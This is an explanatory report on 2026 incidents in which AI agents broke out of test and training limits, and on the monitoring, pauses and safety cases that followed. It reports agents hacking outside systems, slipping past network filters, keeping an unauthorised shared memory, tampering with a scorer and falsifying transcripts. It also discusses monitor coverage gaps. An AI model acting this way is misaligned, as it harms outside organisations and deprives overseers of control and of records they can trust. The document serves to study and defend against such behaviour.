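OpenAI received the alert that led to the discovery eight days after the break-in began, and linked its agents to Hugging Face after nine. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since the first unauthorised internet access. Employees had seen the activity in May and again in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the message board's significance.

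OpenAI has since changed the default response to the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June had traced their alert to real agent activity, so this rule would have required them to stop the test if the system gave the alert its highest rating.

Even this response is slow compared with how fast the agents act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after monitoring detects something worrying. With another 30 minutes for the responders, an agent could run for an hour before anyone paused it, about as long as the long-horizon model took to publish its results. OpenAI aims to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

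A monitor also needs accurate records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. The agents did this to hide how they had obtained their answers, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would read the transcripts. An operator who relies on logs to approve changes would therefore have to keep the logs where the agent cannot alter them, as Kang and colleagues recommend.

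### Other boundaries that did not hold

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and a harmful software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The models were meant to attack only simulated targets, but the configuration did not enforce that limit. Based on the public dates, up to four months could have passed between a breach and its disclosure, but Anthropic may have found some of the breaches much sooner. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

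OpenAI described similar problems in two sets of tests by outside testers, in which its models reached the public internet. The security company Irregular had intended to isolate its tests, while the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could look for their own tools, as a real attacker would. When a test includes the internet, a network block can no longer set its limits, so the testers have to specify which outside systems an agent may touch and enforce that in some other way.

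The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September and says that the agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training the same day, judging by the date it later gave for the end of the pause. If both dates are right, OpenAI detected the incident in less than a day.

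| Incident | Assumed boundary | Where it failed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Results go only to Slack | Enforcement | Not published |
| Hugging Face attack | No internet, no contact between agents | Specification, enforcement and detection | Eight days from the start of the break-in to the alert |
| Anthropic's tests | Simulated targets only | Enforcement, through misconfiguration | At most four months, going by the disclosure |
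| September incident | A filter on network access | Enforcement, through misconfiguration | Probably less than a day |

No one can calculate a failure rate from these incidents, because the companies have not published how many comparable runs stayed within their limits. The count of failures is probably incomplete too. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

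### Leaving a domain and modifying a system

In all of these cases, agents left their operating domain. None of the accounts describes an agent that rewrote its own code or weights, so the incidents are not direct evidence about limits on self-modification. In the Hugging Face case, however, the problem of leaving the domain was closely related to that of self-modification in several ways.

The message board worked as a memory that nobody had authorised. Agents that started later could read and build on what earlier ones had discovered. The board nearly fits Gao and colleagues' definition of self-evolution, although the agents were sharing notes instead of each keeping its own. OpenAI erased the first board in early July without realising what it was, as a side effect of repairing the shared service, but agents soon built another. An operator who forbids an agent to keep a memory therefore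 also has to control every shared place where the agent could write.

OpenAI found that agents tried to probe the limits of the test environment more often during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. OpenAI's training process changed the weights rather than the agents doing so themselves, but it changed them in response to the agents' attempts. A breach that nobody notices during training can therefore affect every later version of a model, even if each update follows the approved procedure.

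Groups of the agents worked on ways to deceive the automatic scorer or tamper with it. The scorer decides which attempts count as successful, so its role is much like that of a gate. In a self-modifying workflow, an agent that escaped its operating domain could use its new access to alter the gate, and so escape its change scope as well.

In a later test, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. The harness and instructions are among the easiest parts of a system for an agent to rewrite, so an agent with permission to edit them could undo most of that reduction without any change to its weights.

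### Pauses in training

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs agents' code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

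To stop the model behind the attack, OpenAI had to know everywhere it was running. Its staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they later found another version, which had seen little use, and shut it down on 29 July.

The restrictions also shifted research to other models. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work with Astra, a forthcoming model, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. This doesn't mean the restriction failed, since its purpose was to keep Astra in more secure environments. But withdrawing permission from one model slows a company's research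 as a whole much less than it slows work on that model, and operators should check that the work does not shift to a model with weaker controls.

After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had tightened security and blocked internet access. OpenAI had also set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed. OpenAI says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, which a persistent model might find.

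OpenAI itself decided when the evidence was good enough to end each pause. METR, an outside AI safety group, checked one part of that evidence, the monitoring system, but for an earlier period. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report on three weeks of work inside the company, examining the system as it stood on 21 July. They estimated that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from the more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

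Even an excellent monitor misses harmful actions in traffic it doesn't cover. If harmful actions are spread evenly, a monitor that covers 75% of traffic and catches 99% of the harmful actions there catches about 74% overall. The share would be lower if agents could choose to act where they weren't monitored. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more powerful models use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives companies a reason to leave some activity out.

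### Promises to pause

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, but a company can also commit in advance to stop under stated conditions, much as a demotion rule defines when an agent loses a level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient to manage the risks.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That June, Anthropic published its evidence on AI-assisted development in *When AI builds itself*. The company made the related argument that if one laboratory stopped alone, the main effect would be to change who was in the lead. It called for a way to slow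 or pause development that several laboratories in different countries could join and verify.

The argument may be correct about competition, but under the revised policy Anthropic could treat two identical models with identical safeguards differently depending on how far behind a rival was. Anthropic can still choose to pause. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes halting external security tests and suspending higher-risk training environments for several weeks. But outsiders can predict such a choice less easily than they can predict how a fixed rule would apply.

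### Safety cases for training

An external rule could reduce the competitive pressure because rivals would have to follow it too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. One possible rule would require developers to present a safety case before starting or continuing a large training run.

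Before the 2026 incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed applying safety cases to training. Under that proposal, developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and development includes training and fine-tuning. This would fill a gap in policies that focus on released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers models used inside the company only in some cases, but the Hugging Face attack, the withdrawal of the long-horizon model and the September incident all involved internal use.

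It is hard to make a safety case for training because the system keeps changing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, but a day into a training run, the model described at the start no longer exists. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Such evidence would let a developer update the case as the model changes, though periodic tests can still miss changes that happen between them.

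A developer could instead base more of the safety case on the environment. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, that part of the argument holds however the weights change, for the same reason that the Simplex proof still holds when the untrusted component is rewritten. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to justify such a claim when the sandbox depends on a large shared service with unknown flaws. The environment also changes, often through updates that seem unrelated to security. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, and recommends using agents to keep trying to break it. A safety case for a training run would therefore need new evidence after changes to either the model or the surrounding software.
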